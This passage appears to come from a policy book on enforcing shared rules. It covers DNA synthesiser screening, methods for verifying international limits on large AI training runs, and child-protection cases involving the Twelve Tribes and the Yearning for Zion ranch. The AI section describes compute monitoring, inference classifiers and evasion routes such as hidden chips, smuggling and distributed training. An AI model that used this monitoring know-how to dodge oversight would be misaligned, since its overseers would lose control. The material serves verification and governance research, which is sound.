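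Britain has only official guidance for users and providers. Ministers were considering legislation in August 2026, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would set binding rules, including screening and reporting duties for some high-risk products and for DNA-making machines. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still listed the act as a proposal in April.

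The American record-keeping rule is in tension with SecureDNA's privacy. Eight years of records could help investigators trace an attack, but a competitor or a hostile government could also use them to learn what a laboratory has been working on. Baum and colleagues suggest storing the orders only as codes and dividing the keys among trusted parties, who would release them after a catastrophe. This would preserve the evidence and make routine browsing difficult, if the parties agreed on what counted as a catastrophe.

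### When the laboratory prints its own DNA

Supplier screening works only as long as people need suppliers to make their DNA. Benchtop synthesisers make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) puts their price at under $50,000. IFP says that few are in use today but that they are on track to make longer sequences and to spread widely. It knows of nobody who works full-time on securing them.

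The new American policy moves screening into the synthesiser itself. A machine bought under the policy must block any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. SecureDNA's design suits this well because its software can run on a $50 computer and checking a job for hazards reveals little about it. This is much less intrusive than a freedom tag, since a community could print its own DNA without telling outsiders what it was making, as long as nothing matched a hazard.

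A lock on a laboratory's synthesiser is harder to rely on than a check at a distant company, because the person under suspicion has the machine. An enforcer has to know who owns each synthesiser and whether its lock still works. It could register sales and have inspectors examine the machines, much as the IAEA checks its seals. This would not require searching anyone's home while the machines remain few and hard to build. Older machines are already outside the system. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the American policy, quotes the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall's concern that the policy covers only new equipment and merely encourages manufacturers to take back the old.

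Gronvall also notes that researchers can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch, so IFP wants controls on collections of live pathogens and on laboratories that do experiments for hire. These are still narrow checks on identifiable places, and each could make up for some weakness in the others. Baum and colleagues themselves expect screening to be useful for what may be many years before advances in biological design gradually make it less effective.

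If one person could eventually build an unlocked synthesiser from ordinary parts and use it to make a pandemic pathogen, registering machines would no longer help. The world would then have a Type-1 vulnerability, with no chokepoint for stopping that person. Air filters and rapid vaccines could still reduce the damage, but an enforcer trying to prevent every attempt would have to monitor what people did in their laboratories, and later in their homes and garages.

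## Verifying limits on large-scale AI development

Training an AI model means running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The biggest training runs occupy many thousands of specialised chips for months, so nobody can train a leading model at home. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the price of one such chip at tens of thousands of dollars, and reports that the developer Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

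A common framework might restrict large AI training runs because the resulting models could help people make weapons of mass destruction, or because nobody could be sure of controlling them. As long as training dangerous models takes large numbers of AI chips, those chips are a chokepoint for enforcing the restriction.

### What makes a large training run visible

Fewer than 20 factories can make the chips, according to Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The chips also need a lot of electricity. A data centre with 5,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. At that rate, a run on 100,000 H100s would need about 120 megawatts, a very large building and enough equipment to cool it.

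Electricity use is a poor way to identify smaller AI sites, because roughly 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts and more than 80 per cent of the industry's power goes to work other than AI. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for suspicious buildings. An enforcer could record each sale, then send inspectors to count the chips at their destination and install cameras to show whether anyone moves them.

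Counting chips does not show what they are used for. The same chips can train a forbidden model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. An inspector who read all the operator's code could tell the difference, but would also see the operator's most valuable secrets. Much of the research on AI verification is about how to check what chips are used for without revealing those secrets.

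### Six layers of checks

The most detailed plan, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), covers rules on AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. Operators first declare which chips they own and how they use them. The enforcer then has to establish that the declared work happened as described and complied with the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that no large group of chips went undeclared.

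A cheat would choose whichever breach is hardest to detect. If the enforcer has a 90 per cent chance of catching a false description but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a secret data centre, the system's chance of catching a cheat is little better than 20 per cent. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four points if fully developed.

| Layer | What it could detect | What it exposes | State of development in 2025 |
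|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Work that differs from the declaration | Code and data, though sealed processing could limit the enforcer to test results | Common in simple forms, but not secure enough against a hostile state |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Samples of that traffic, for analysis on a trusted device | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
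| Sensors for power, heat and the like | More computing than the operator declared | Physical readings, plus declared code and data for re-running on trusted chips | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that staff know about | What staff choose to report, within an agreed scope | Nearly ready, but reliability unclear |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts of the work | Answers to agreed questions | Nearly ready, but reliability unclear |
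| National intelligence | Any breach, including secret sites | Possibly far more than the rule requires | Already in use, but hard for third parties to check |

Features built into the chips offer the clearest view of how they are used. With secure boot, a chip starts only if its basic software is approved, and that software can sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. Confidential Computing isolates a computation, so an enforcer can test a secret model and see only the result. However, researchers with small budgets have broken comparable features made by leading companies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in chips they have already sold, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

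External devices avoid some of this trouble because engineers can design them for security and add them to existing chips. They let an enforcer account for computing time much as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium. In 100 days, 10,000 chips supply 1 million chip-days. The operator declares how it used those chip-days, and the enforcer re-runs random pieces of the declared work to see whether the results match. If 5 per cent of the pieces were false, 60 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Power readings help show whether the chips also did undeclared work.

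Suppose the enforcer can account for 950,000 of the chip-days. The remaining 50,000 are equivalent to 500 chips running the whole time. That gap matters a great deal if 500 chips are enough for a forbidden run, but hardly at all if one takes 100,000. Baker and colleagues accept that external devices will leave such gaps, and expect the devices to be most useful in the early years of an agreement.

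People could provide evidence sooner than new hardware could. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, any of whom might report a breach. They suggest letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet the enforcer's staff regularly in person. As AI takes over more of the work, there may be fewer people who could report a breach. A close-knit autonomous community could lack willing informants from the start, since its engineers might all support the project.

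### Revealing records one at a time

A government may be willing to show some of its AI records now and others only once it trusts the other side more. The other side will want to be sure that nobody changes the withheld records in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart describe a solution called cryptographic escrow, in which a country commits to its full set of records at the start and decrypts selected parts later, for example as talks progress.

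An operator can do this with a Merkle tree. Suppose it has eight records. It adds a random number to each, so that nobody can identify a record by guessing its contents, and hashes the result into a short code, as SecureDNA does with fragments of DNA. It then hashes the eight codes in pairs to get four, and repeats this to get two, then one. The operator gives the enforcer only this last hash.

To reveal the fifth record, the operator shows it with its random number and three of the intermediate hashes. The enforcer uses these to recompute the last hash. If it matches, the record is the one the operator committed to. The other seven records remain secret. Revealing one record from a set of about a million would take only 20 intermediate hashes.

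*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) applies Merkle trees to the model itself. A developer commits to a model and can later reveal individual entries to help prove that an output came from it, without revealing the rest. Commitments solve the edit problem that Bluemke and colleagues describe, since any later change would alter the final hash. But they cannot show that the original record was true, so the enforcer still needs to re-run some of the work.

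### "Permitted" or "not permitted"

An agreement might allow a model to exist but forbid certain uses, such as designing weapons. Checking this requires monitoring inference (the running of a finished model), but the requests may include state secrets or private conversations. Scher and Thiergart propose that one country write a classifier, a small program that sorts requests and the model's answers, and that the other country run it in its own data centres. The classifier can send back only a verdict, such as "permitted" or "not permitted".

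The monitored country can confirm how little information leaves, but it cannot read the classifier or see the verdicts, because either might help it disguise forbidden requests. A multinational committee working on computers with no outside connection could examine anything the classifier marks "not permitted". Scher and Thiergart estimated that such a system would take one to two years to develop and add less than 10 per cent to the cost of running the model.

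The classifier could miss most violations and still be useful, because a serious project would need many requests. If it recognised only one forbidden request in 100, a project that made 1,000 of them would have a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of going undetected, or about 1 in 23,000. This assumes that each request is an independent test, but a classifier that misses one request will probably miss similar ones too.

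False alarms are harder to tolerate, because with a billion requests a day, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would send the committee 10,000 innocent requests daily. A broad rule such as "nothing about cybersecurity" is easier to apply than "no offensive cyber operations", but it blocks a lot of legitimate work. The verdicts can also leak information when taken together. A billion one-bit answers amount to 125 megabytes, so the monitored country might insist on limiting the total amount of data they reveal.

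The classifier can check only what passes through it, so the enforcer has to know where every copy of the model is running. Scher and Thiergart think this is most realistic if the weights never leave a few heavily guarded data centres.

### Tests and laws up to late 2026

Parts of this have been tested in practice. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined to run safety tests confidentially. The pilot supports the basic method, but the partners were willing, so it provides little evidence of how well the method would work against a hostile state.

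*Beyond Training* (2026) rates it as achievable in the near term for a third party to confirm that a given answer came from a specific model running in a sealed part of a chip. Cloud companies already sell the underlying technology and could adapt it within two or three years if a regulator required it. In September 2026, Google's and Amazon's main services for running models did not offer such proof, and Anthropic and OpenAI did not document any. The paper is more optimistic about chip security than Baker and colleagues, partly because it is easier for a regulator to check companies than for a state to check a determined rival.

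Lawmakers have focused on a simpler problem, which is tracking where chips are. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smuggling is common. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to reveal illegal diversion.

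One option is a ping-based location check, in which trusted servers exchange signals with a chip and time the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The check gives the chip's rough region without revealing what the chip is computing, but it depends on the chip's identifying key staying secret.

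Three researchers at Georgetown University's CSET, one of whom Tavenner interviewed, compared five ways to check the location of chips, including video inspections and satellite positioning. They found that only ping-based checks and physical inspections were accurate, secure, verifiable and repeatable enough. They also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. They still recommend physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

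The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster says Nvidia put nothing in writing.

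Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement. That version also lists "periodic" site audits as an acceptable method, but Rehman argues that they should be random or at very short notice. In mid-November, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in its annual defence legislation.

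Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or training a model for a customer with ties to China. Supporters such as the CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, reply that location checks protect privacy and would let American companies export more chips safely. That is a fair defence of the bill as an anti-smuggling measure, but checking how chips are used would still require the heavier methods that Baker and colleagues describe.

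### How quickly a threshold erodes

Suppose that a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing. If training efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the same run on the same kind of chip will need 100,000 / rᵗ chips after t years. It will need only 1,000 when rᵗ = 100, so:

t = ln 100 / ln r

Scher and Thiergart use a value of about 3 for r, which gives 4.2 years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6, but other estimates go well beyond it. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates 1.6 for gains when the amount of data and the model size are held fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers a tenfold yearly gain possible but calls the evidence very uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is about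 developers catching up to abilities that others have already reached.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Years until 1,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 9.8 |
| 2 times | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 2.0 |
| 60 times | 1.1 |

Small developers may not get the full benefit of better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many improvements save more computing in large runs than in small ones, so the decline to 1,000 chips could take longer than these figures suggest, although better chips would speed it up.

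The price of using a finished model can fall because companies compete or hardware gets cheaper, even if training a model takes as much computing as before. *The Price of Progress* (2025) removes both effects and attributes a roughly threefold yearly gain to better algorithms. This figure's similarity to the training figure does not justify substituting one for the other. An enforcer that set its threshold by falling prices could badly misjudge how many chips a forbidden training run needs.

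As the threshold falls, the enforcer has more places to watch. Distributed training, which spreads a run over several sites, adds more. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each doing the work of one with 100,000. For a world with 4 million AI chips, about as many data-centre processors as Nvidia is estimated to have shipped in 2023, the table shows the largest number of sites that could each hold enough chips to matter.

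| Chips needed for a forbidden run | If one site must hold them all | If 20 sites can share the run |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

The real numbers would be lower because many chips sit in very large data centres. But in the last case, even a site with only 50 chips would matter, so inspections could extend to university departments and small businesses. This would make a narrow check on an industry much more like general monitoring.

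Baker and colleagues would raise the threshold as the leading training runs grow, so that verification covers the most advanced models and the list of sites could stay short. Governments could then study new dangers and prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap to develop. If defences took longer, governments could delay this by limiting chip production or large experiments on new algorithms, which Baker and colleagues acknowledge would be costly.

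### Hidden chips, leaked secrets and small models

A state could keep chips in a secret facility, as Iraq hid its magnets next door to the inspectors. Tracking chips from the factory would make this harder, but tracking works less well for chips already sold. The estimated 450,000 smuggled chips could fill 90 sites of 5,000 chips each. Baker and colleagues hope to trace many existing chips, and they point out that a hidden data centre also needs builders, suppliers and technicians who might reveal it.

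Scher and Thiergart propose countering distributed training by restricting the connections between chips. In ordinary training, groups of chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights. For Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights, they estimate that each group of 128 chips would send about 131 gigabytes a second during training but would need only about 85 kilobytes a second to answer text questions, roughly 1.5 million times less.

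An enforcer could therefore permit fast connections within each group but allow only about 125 kilobytes a second in or out. Even if better methods cut training traffic ten-thousandfold, training would still need about 13 megabytes a second, so the limit would slow it about a hundredfold. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without reading any code. The limit would obstruct some lawful work, such as generating video, and the enforcer would have to revise it as training methods changed. Scher and Thiergart present their figures as an illustration rather than a finished standard.

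Operators also fear that the enforcer's equipment could spy on them. Baker and colleagues propose simple devices with published designs that both sides can inspect. They suggest re-running declared work on a computing cluster where the enforcer supplies and guards the chips while the operator controls everything that leaves the room. Even a list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, and Iran expresses the same fear about its uranium. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

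Some proposed chips would enforce the limits as well as check compliance, by refusing to run unapproved work. But whoever controlled the approvals could also shut down a community's hospital computers in an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to agree before anyone can use this power, much like Drexler's multi-key permissions.

None of these measures would stop a small but dangerous model. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale computing out of their plan, partly to limit government overreach, but they acknowledge that a few copies of an advanced model could also do harm. Scher and Thiergart note that people can already run small models on laptops, and they doubt that any authority could control all consumer hardware. Once a dangerous model could run on such hardware, chip counts and cable limits would no longer contain it, and governments would have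 to rely mainly on defences against its misuse.

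## The Twelve Tribes in Germany: children who could not complain

The Twelve Tribes is a communal Christian group that began in Tennessee in 1972. In 2013 about 100 of its members lived at Klosterzimmern, a former monastery in Bavaria, and about 20 more in the village of Wörnitz. They believed the Bible required them to discipline children with a rod, which anyone can cut from a hedge. German law gives every child a right to an upbringing without violence, so the community was breaching a harm floor.

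Six former members told a family court how the community disciplined children, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Wetjen and Others v. Germany* (2018). They said adults wrapped babies tightly to suppress any urge to move, and continued until the child was about three. Adults then caned the child, usually until about the age of twelve. Whichever adult was supervising the children punished them, and the community pressured parents to conform.

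### What the authorities knew before the film

These beliefs were publicly known. *Misshandlung von Kindern in der Sekte „Zwölf Stämme“* (Bause, Hartmann and colleagues, 2013), a motion by Green members of the Bavarian parliament, lists the warnings. Between 2003 and 2006 the authorities imposed heavy fines on the group for keeping its children out of school. In 2006 parliament debated a licence for the group to run its own school, and heard that the group considered corporal punishment a suitable teaching method. The group got the licence. In May 2011 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported systematic beatings, citing former members.

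The motion is an opposition party's case against a government and consists mostly of questions. But the European judgments also record that the press published a former member's account in 2012. Youth offices (the local child protection authorities) visited both sites in 2012 and 2013. Officials also discussed caning and schooling with the group's spokesmen at the education ministry. The judgments mention no evidence of caning from these visits.

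On 16 August 2013 a television reporter gave the authorities footage from a hidden camera at Klosterzimmern. It showed ten canings of children aged three to twelve, and the reporter said that in most cases the adult was not the child's parent. Five days later the family court heard the six former members. By 3 September two courts had transferred key parental rights over all the children at both sites to the youth offices.

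The film prompted the authorities to act, but the German courts relied mainly on former members to establish that the community caned its children, as the European Court of Human Rights noted. Investigators could have looked for such witnesses at least a year earlier. The delay therefore resulted as much from how officials treated the evidence they had as from how little they could see, which weakens any argument that uses this case to justify general surveillance.

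### Forty children

About 130 police officers went with the youth offices to the two sites on 5 September. DW's *German Christian sect raided* (2013) reports that the authorities took 28 children from Klosterzimmern and 12 from the second site. The scholars Palmer and Frisk, who wrote their critical account, *Update on the Raid of the Children of the Twelve Tribes*, from the community's farm, count 16 families and say the raid caught them asleep. The police found eight wooden rods. Doctors who examined the children of the four families that later went to the European Court found no physical sign of beating.

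The courts then considered the families one by one.

| Family | Children in September 2013 | What the courts heard | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wetjen | Son, 2 | The parents quoted the Bible and would not say whether they had caned him | He went to a foster family |
| Schott | Daughters, 14, 11 and 9 | The eldest said that adults had caned all three; the others refused to answer | The eldest went home in December 2013; the interim order on her sisters stood |
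| Tlapak | Son, 1 | An expert thought it almost certain that his parents would cane him | He stayed in care; his parents moved to the Czech Republic |
| Pingen | Two daughters, 3, and a baby son | The girls said their parents had hit them with a rod, later adding that it happened daily | The girls stayed with an aunt's family; the son went abroad with his parents |

The eldest Schott girl gave some of the best evidence, though she and her sisters wanted to go home. She said her canings had stopped after her Bat Mitzvah, so the court decided she was no longer in danger and sent her back. By then she had been away for about three months. The authorities had removed every child before asking which were at risk, as Texas had done at a polygamist ranch in 2008.

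For the youngest children, the courts had to predict whether their parents would cane them. *Tlapak and Others v. Germany* (European Court of Human Rights, 2018) reports that the court's expert found the Tlapaks loving towards their son but convinced that caning was necessary. The family court in the Pingen case explained that the law aimed to prevent imminent harm, not to punish parents for past abuse or for their opinions. In practice, the parents' opinions were a large part of the evidence. Relying on opinions to enforce a harm floor is uncomfortable in a society that lets people believe what they like, though these parents had also told the courts that they approved of caning and, in the Pingens' case, that they had used it.

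The family court tried to broker agreements that would return the children. The talks with the Tlapaks failed partly because the parents would not agree to a state school and play therapy for their son. The Pingens offered to come back to Germany for two months of supervised reunion and then move the whole family to the Czech Republic. The youth office refused because it did not believe they had given up caning.

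### Why visits were not enough

The parents argued at the European Court of Human Rights that caning was not abuse, that separation had hurt their children more than caning could, and that Germany had not tried anything milder. The Wetjens and Schotts added that the footage was illegal and showed none of them. In March 2018 the Court unanimously found that the removals had not violated the right to family life.

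The European Court of Human Rights accepted that splitting up a family is a last resort. But it found that the German courts had looked at each child's age and risk, and had acted because of the caning, whatever the religious reasons for it. Training the parents would not have helped, since they regarded caning as a religious duty, and a parent who gave it up could not have protected a child from the other adults. The Court did not decide whether the caning was severe enough to count as degrading treatment under the European Convention on Human Rights, or try to assess whether separation or caning did more damage. Germany had already conceded that the interim orders on the Wetjen and Schott children had lasted too long, and the Court told it to pay the two families a total of €17,000.

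The judges also considered whether the youth office could have left the children at home and monitored them more closely. The expert had said that the marks of caning soon fade and that the psychological effects take a long time to show. An unannounced visitor would see the marks only if they happened to arrive just after a punishment. The European Court of Human Rights agreed that visits and closer monitoring could not effectively protect the children.

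How far that is right depends on how often a child is caned. Suppose, using invented figures, that a mark on her hand is visible for two hours of a 12-hour day. If an adult canes her every day, one visit at a random time has a one-in-six chance of finding a mark, and ten visits have an 84 per cent chance of finding at least one. If he canes her once a month, ten visits have only about a 5 per cent chance. Frequent visits could therefore expose daily caning if nobody kept the child out of sight. But they would expose it only after it had happened many times, and inspectors would also have to examine the bodies of unharmed children.

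### Where the families went

The authorities had incomplete knowledge of the group even on the day of the raids. Radio Prague's *Twelve Tribes sect may have smuggled children to Czech Republic* cites a *Der Spiegel* report that the group had another base in eastern Germany, unknown to the authorities, and that neighbours said ten children had disappeared from it. Two girls vanished from foster care on 16 September 2013, and Bause and colleagues say they were traced to Switzerland. Years later, an 11-year-old girl went running from her Bavarian foster home and did not return, according to CNN Prima News' *V Německu při běhání zmizela 11letá dívka*. German media reported that she was with her biological parents, who had links to the group.

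TVP World's *Czech police probe Christian sect with history of alleged child kidnapping and abuse* (2025) reports 11 kidnapping charges over children whose parents took them back from their guardians. Some members had moved to the western Czech Republic, where local authorities refused them a school of their own. In April 2025 Czech police were looking into a report about the group but would not disclose its allegations.

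Moving abroad worked partly because a youth office's powers end at the border. One reason the German courts gave for keeping the Pingen girls in care was that no official could supervise their parents in another country. Social Democrats in the Bavarian parliament wanted the state to pass what it knew about the group to the Austrian authorities (Rinderspacher, Waldmann and colleagues, 2014, *Informationen über die Sekte „Zwölf Stämme“ weitergeben!*). A common framework with one enforcer would close this gap, but only if the enforcer kept records on families and followed them from one community to the next.

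### Why harm at home is hard to detect

Nuclear inspectors can start with the places that handle uranium. Caning needs only a stick, an adult and a child, which every community has, so inspectors have no similar list of places to check. The evidence also fades sooner. Uranium enrichment leaves particles that laboratories can identify years later, but any marks on the Twelve Tribes children had gone by the time a doctor examined them.

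Enforcers of a rule on AI training can ignore small users as long as a dangerous run takes thousands of chips. But a harm floor protects each person and can be completely breached within one household, so they cannot exempt a community from it for being small.

The other difficulty is getting witnesses to testify. A chemist who discovers that his employer is making nerve gas can resign and report it, but a child depends on the people she would be accusing for food, shelter and affection, and may think they are right to hit her. The two younger Schott girls would not answer questions about caning even after a month away from home. Other adults in the community had either done the same things or accepted them. To find out what happened, an enforcer therefore has to get testimony from people with strong reasons not to give it, or observe private life directly. This is the argument that protecting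 insiders requires deeper surveillance than restricting technology does.

Surveillance to protect children need not be complete. In Bostrom's worst case, one missed plotter could kill billions, so a detector that finds nearly all of them may still fail. An enforcer that finds only half of the children in danger fails the rest, but it still helps the ones it finds. Imperfect checks are therefore worth much more for protecting children than for preventing such an attack, and the enforcer can stop adding checks when the next one would do more harm to families than good.

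Abuse is also far more common than plotting to destroy civilisation, so an equally accurate detector would raise fewer false alarms for each real case. The detector imagined for Bostrom's Panopticon, with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, flagged about 1,000 innocent people for each plotter. If adults physically abuse 4 per cent of children in a given year, the same detector would flag only about one child who had not been abused for every 40 who had. No real test for abuse is nearly that accurate, and a mistake can lead to a child being taken from her home.

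### How much abuse stays hidden

The figure of 4 per cent comes from a 2009 review in *The Lancet* of studies from high-income countries. Ruth Gilbert and colleagues estimated that 4 to 16 per cent of children are physically abused each year, and found that officially confirmed maltreatment was less than a tenth of the total that surveys implied. Surveys include unreported cases because researchers ask victims or parents directly. But they also often count acts that a social worker would not classify as abuse, which explains part of the gap.

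In 2015, Marije Stoltenborgh and colleagues combined studies from around the world. In surveys, about 226 in every 1,000 people reported childhood physical abuse, while studies based on professionals and official records found about 3 children in 1,000. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the first figure mostly covers a whole childhood and the second mostly a single year. But even if professionals noticed 3 different children in every 1,000 each year for 18 years, the total would be 54, less than a quarter of the survey figure.

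Those who do tell someone may take decades. Australia's Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse, which reported in 2017, heard from thousands of survivors in private sessions. On average they had taken 23.9 years to tell anyone, and men had taken longer than women. Because these survivors volunteered to speak, their accounts can't be used to estimate how common abuse was. The average also leaves out anyone who has never told. Delays may be shorter now, since many of the survivors were describing institutions of the 1950s to 1980s, when children had less reason to expect to be believed. Still, the finding shows that an institution can go a generation without a complaint while abuse is taking place inside it, so an enforcer should not treat a lack of complaints as evidence of safety.

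### Signs that reach the outside

Some harms to members are much easier to detect than caning. A death leaves a body, and a doctor can recognise an old fracture, severe malnutrition or genital mutilation long after the event. TVP World mentions that authorities investigated suspicious infant deaths in other Twelve Tribes communities. Authorities can also discover that a child is missing by comparing records of births and deaths with school rolls, without entering a house.

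Registers work only for children who are on them. In 2019 Dutch authorities found six young adults whose father had kept them in seclusion on a farm at Ruinerwold for more than ten years. None appeared in official records, so no school had noticed their absence. The eldest eventually walked out and spoke to people in the village. The Saudi newspaper Okaz describes the trial in Siegen, in western Germany, of a mother accused of hiding her daughter at home for seven years without school or medical care. German newspapers reported in 2022 that she had told the authorities they were moving to Italy. A letter asking Italy to confirm their arrival could have exposed the story.

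Keeping children out of school can also lead to a severe response, even when nobody has hit anyone. German authorities took four children from their home for three weeks because their parents persistently refused to send them to school, and the European Court found no violation, according to BayRVR's *Partial withdrawal of parental authority and removal of children from family home* (2019).

Clear signs do not help if nobody acts on them. RTL's *Nachbarn hören Kinder verzweifelt schreien! Was passierte in diesem Kinderheim?* (2026) reports allegations about a children's home in the Allgäu, in southern Germany. Children ran away, neighbours heard cries for help and police reportedly went there repeatedly, but the home stayed open for nearly three years. Prosecutors are still investigating.

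Dangerous technology can also be hard to detect. A person who runs a harmful AI model on a laptop, or who one day makes a pathogen on a home-built synthesiser, leaves as little outside evidence as a parent who hits a child with a rod. The amount of surveillance an enforcer needs therefore depends less on whom the rule protects than on whether a breach leaves evidence where outsiders can reasonably check. Harm-floor breaches more often leave no such evidence, and AI and biology may make breaches of some technology bans just as hard to detect.

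### Teachers, doctors and visitors

Most children outside closed communities regularly meet adults their families do not control. These contacts reveal many harms without cameras, though less about caning than about most other harms.

| Outside contact | What it can reveal | What it could have shown at Klosterzimmern |
|---|---|---|
| Birth and death registers | A hidden child or a run of infant deaths | How many children lived there |
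| School attendance | Children who never appear | Truancy, which officials had known about since 2003 |
| Medical examination | Lasting injuries and neglect | Probably no caning, since doctors found no marks |
| A teacher from outside | Changes over months, and remarks in passing | Possibly a good deal, but the community had its own school |
| A private conversation | Whatever the child is willing to tell | Caning, from some children |

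When schools close, child protection agencies lose much of this information. Jason Baron, Ezra Goldstein and Cullen Wallace found in 2020 that Florida received about 15,000 fewer allegations of child maltreatment in March and April of that year than expected from earlier trends, a drop of 27 per cent. They attributed the drop largely to school closures, though the rest of the lockdown may have contributed. The study counted allegations, so it cannot show how many of the missing ones were true.

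Many governments go further and require professionals to report suspicions. In 2009, Western Australia began requiring doctors, nurses, midwives, teachers and police to report suspected child sexual abuse. Ben Mathews and colleagues compared the three years before the law with the four years after it. Reports from these professions rose from an average of 662 a year to 2,448, investigations from 451 to 1,363, and confirmed cases from 160 to 327.

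After the law, the authorities identified twice as many abused children. There were also about 900 more investigations a year, but only 167 more confirmed cases. Some of the other investigations must have disturbed innocent families, though an unconfirmed report may still be true. The study had no comparison state, so training and publicity may account for part of the rise. A duty to report helps only children who meet a professional with that duty. A community that teaches and treats its own children can avoid the system, unless its teachers and nurses will report their neighbours.

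Regular home visits have been more successful at supporting parents than at catching abusive ones. In a trial that David Olds and colleagues ran in Elmira, New York, nurses visited mothers during pregnancy and the child's first two years. Fifteen years later, these mothers averaged 0.29 confirmed reports of abuse or neglect, compared with 0.54 for mothers without visits. The mothers were assigned at random, so the difference is good evidence that the visits worked there. A much larger trial in England, with teenage mothers who already had access to free health visiting, found no clear reduction in maltreatment. In both trials the women had agreed to take part. A visitor would probably help less and see less in a community that regards her as a spy.

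A narrower measure would let every child talk regularly and in private with the same outside adult. Alexander's UniGov already sends a representative to teach every child about other communities, and the same person could hold these talks. The Twelve Tribes proceedings are slight evidence that this could work. Of the five girls in the four families, three told a judge about caning and two refused to talk about it. But all five were living away from home when the judges asked. A girl who expected to go back that evening might have said nothing, particularly if she knew that an honest answer could lead the police to take her sisters away.

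## The Yearning for Zion ranch: enforcement set off by a complaint

In the spring of 2008, a caller said she was sixteen, pregnant and trapped on the Yearning for Zion ranch in Texas, a fenced property of about 1,700 acres with a guard house at its locked gate. The residents belonged to the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints (FLDS), a polygamist sect that had broken away from the Mormon church. Texas officials believed the call was real and went in to find the girl. Within days they had removed every child from the ranch.

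This was complaint-triggered enforcement, in which the enforcer looks inside a community only after someone reports a breach. It seems to offer a way to protect insiders without watching everyone, which the Twelve Tribes case lacked, but here the complaint came from a caller posing as a girl who did not exist.

### From one caller to every child

The caller rang a crisis line in San Angelo six times over two days, according to Chief Justice Woodfin Jones (2011) in *Michael Emack v. State*. She gave her name as Sarah Jessop Barlow and said that her husband, 49-year-old Dale Barlow, beat and sexually abused her. She said she had an eight-month-old daughter and was afraid to try to escape. A Texas Ranger interviewed the crisis line's staff and confirmed that a man named Dale Barlow was on probation in Arizona for conspiring to commit sexual assault of a minor. A judge then issued a search warrant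 and an order letting state child protection caseworkers see Sarah and her baby.

| Date in 2008 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29–30 March | The crisis line receives the calls |
| 3 April | Police and caseworkers enter the ranch at about 9 p.m. |
| 4 April | Caseworkers take 18 girls into custody without a court order |
| 6 April | The state has 246 children in its care; a judge signs a second search warrant |
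| 7 April | The judge gives the state temporary custody of the 401 children then in its shelter |
| 13 April | Investigators discover that the calls were a hoax |
| 17–18 April | After a two-day hearing, the judge keeps all the children in state custody |
| 22 May | An appeals court rules for 38 mothers who want their children back |
| 29 May | The Texas Supreme Court agrees |
| June | The children go home |

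The order covered one girl and her daughter, but the caseworkers immediately began interviewing every girl aged 7 to 17. Several said they were married to adult men on the ranch and had children with them. These were "spiritual" marriages with no legal force. The police found neither Sarah nor Dale Barlow, who was living in Arizona. They eventually traced the calls to a woman in Colorado.

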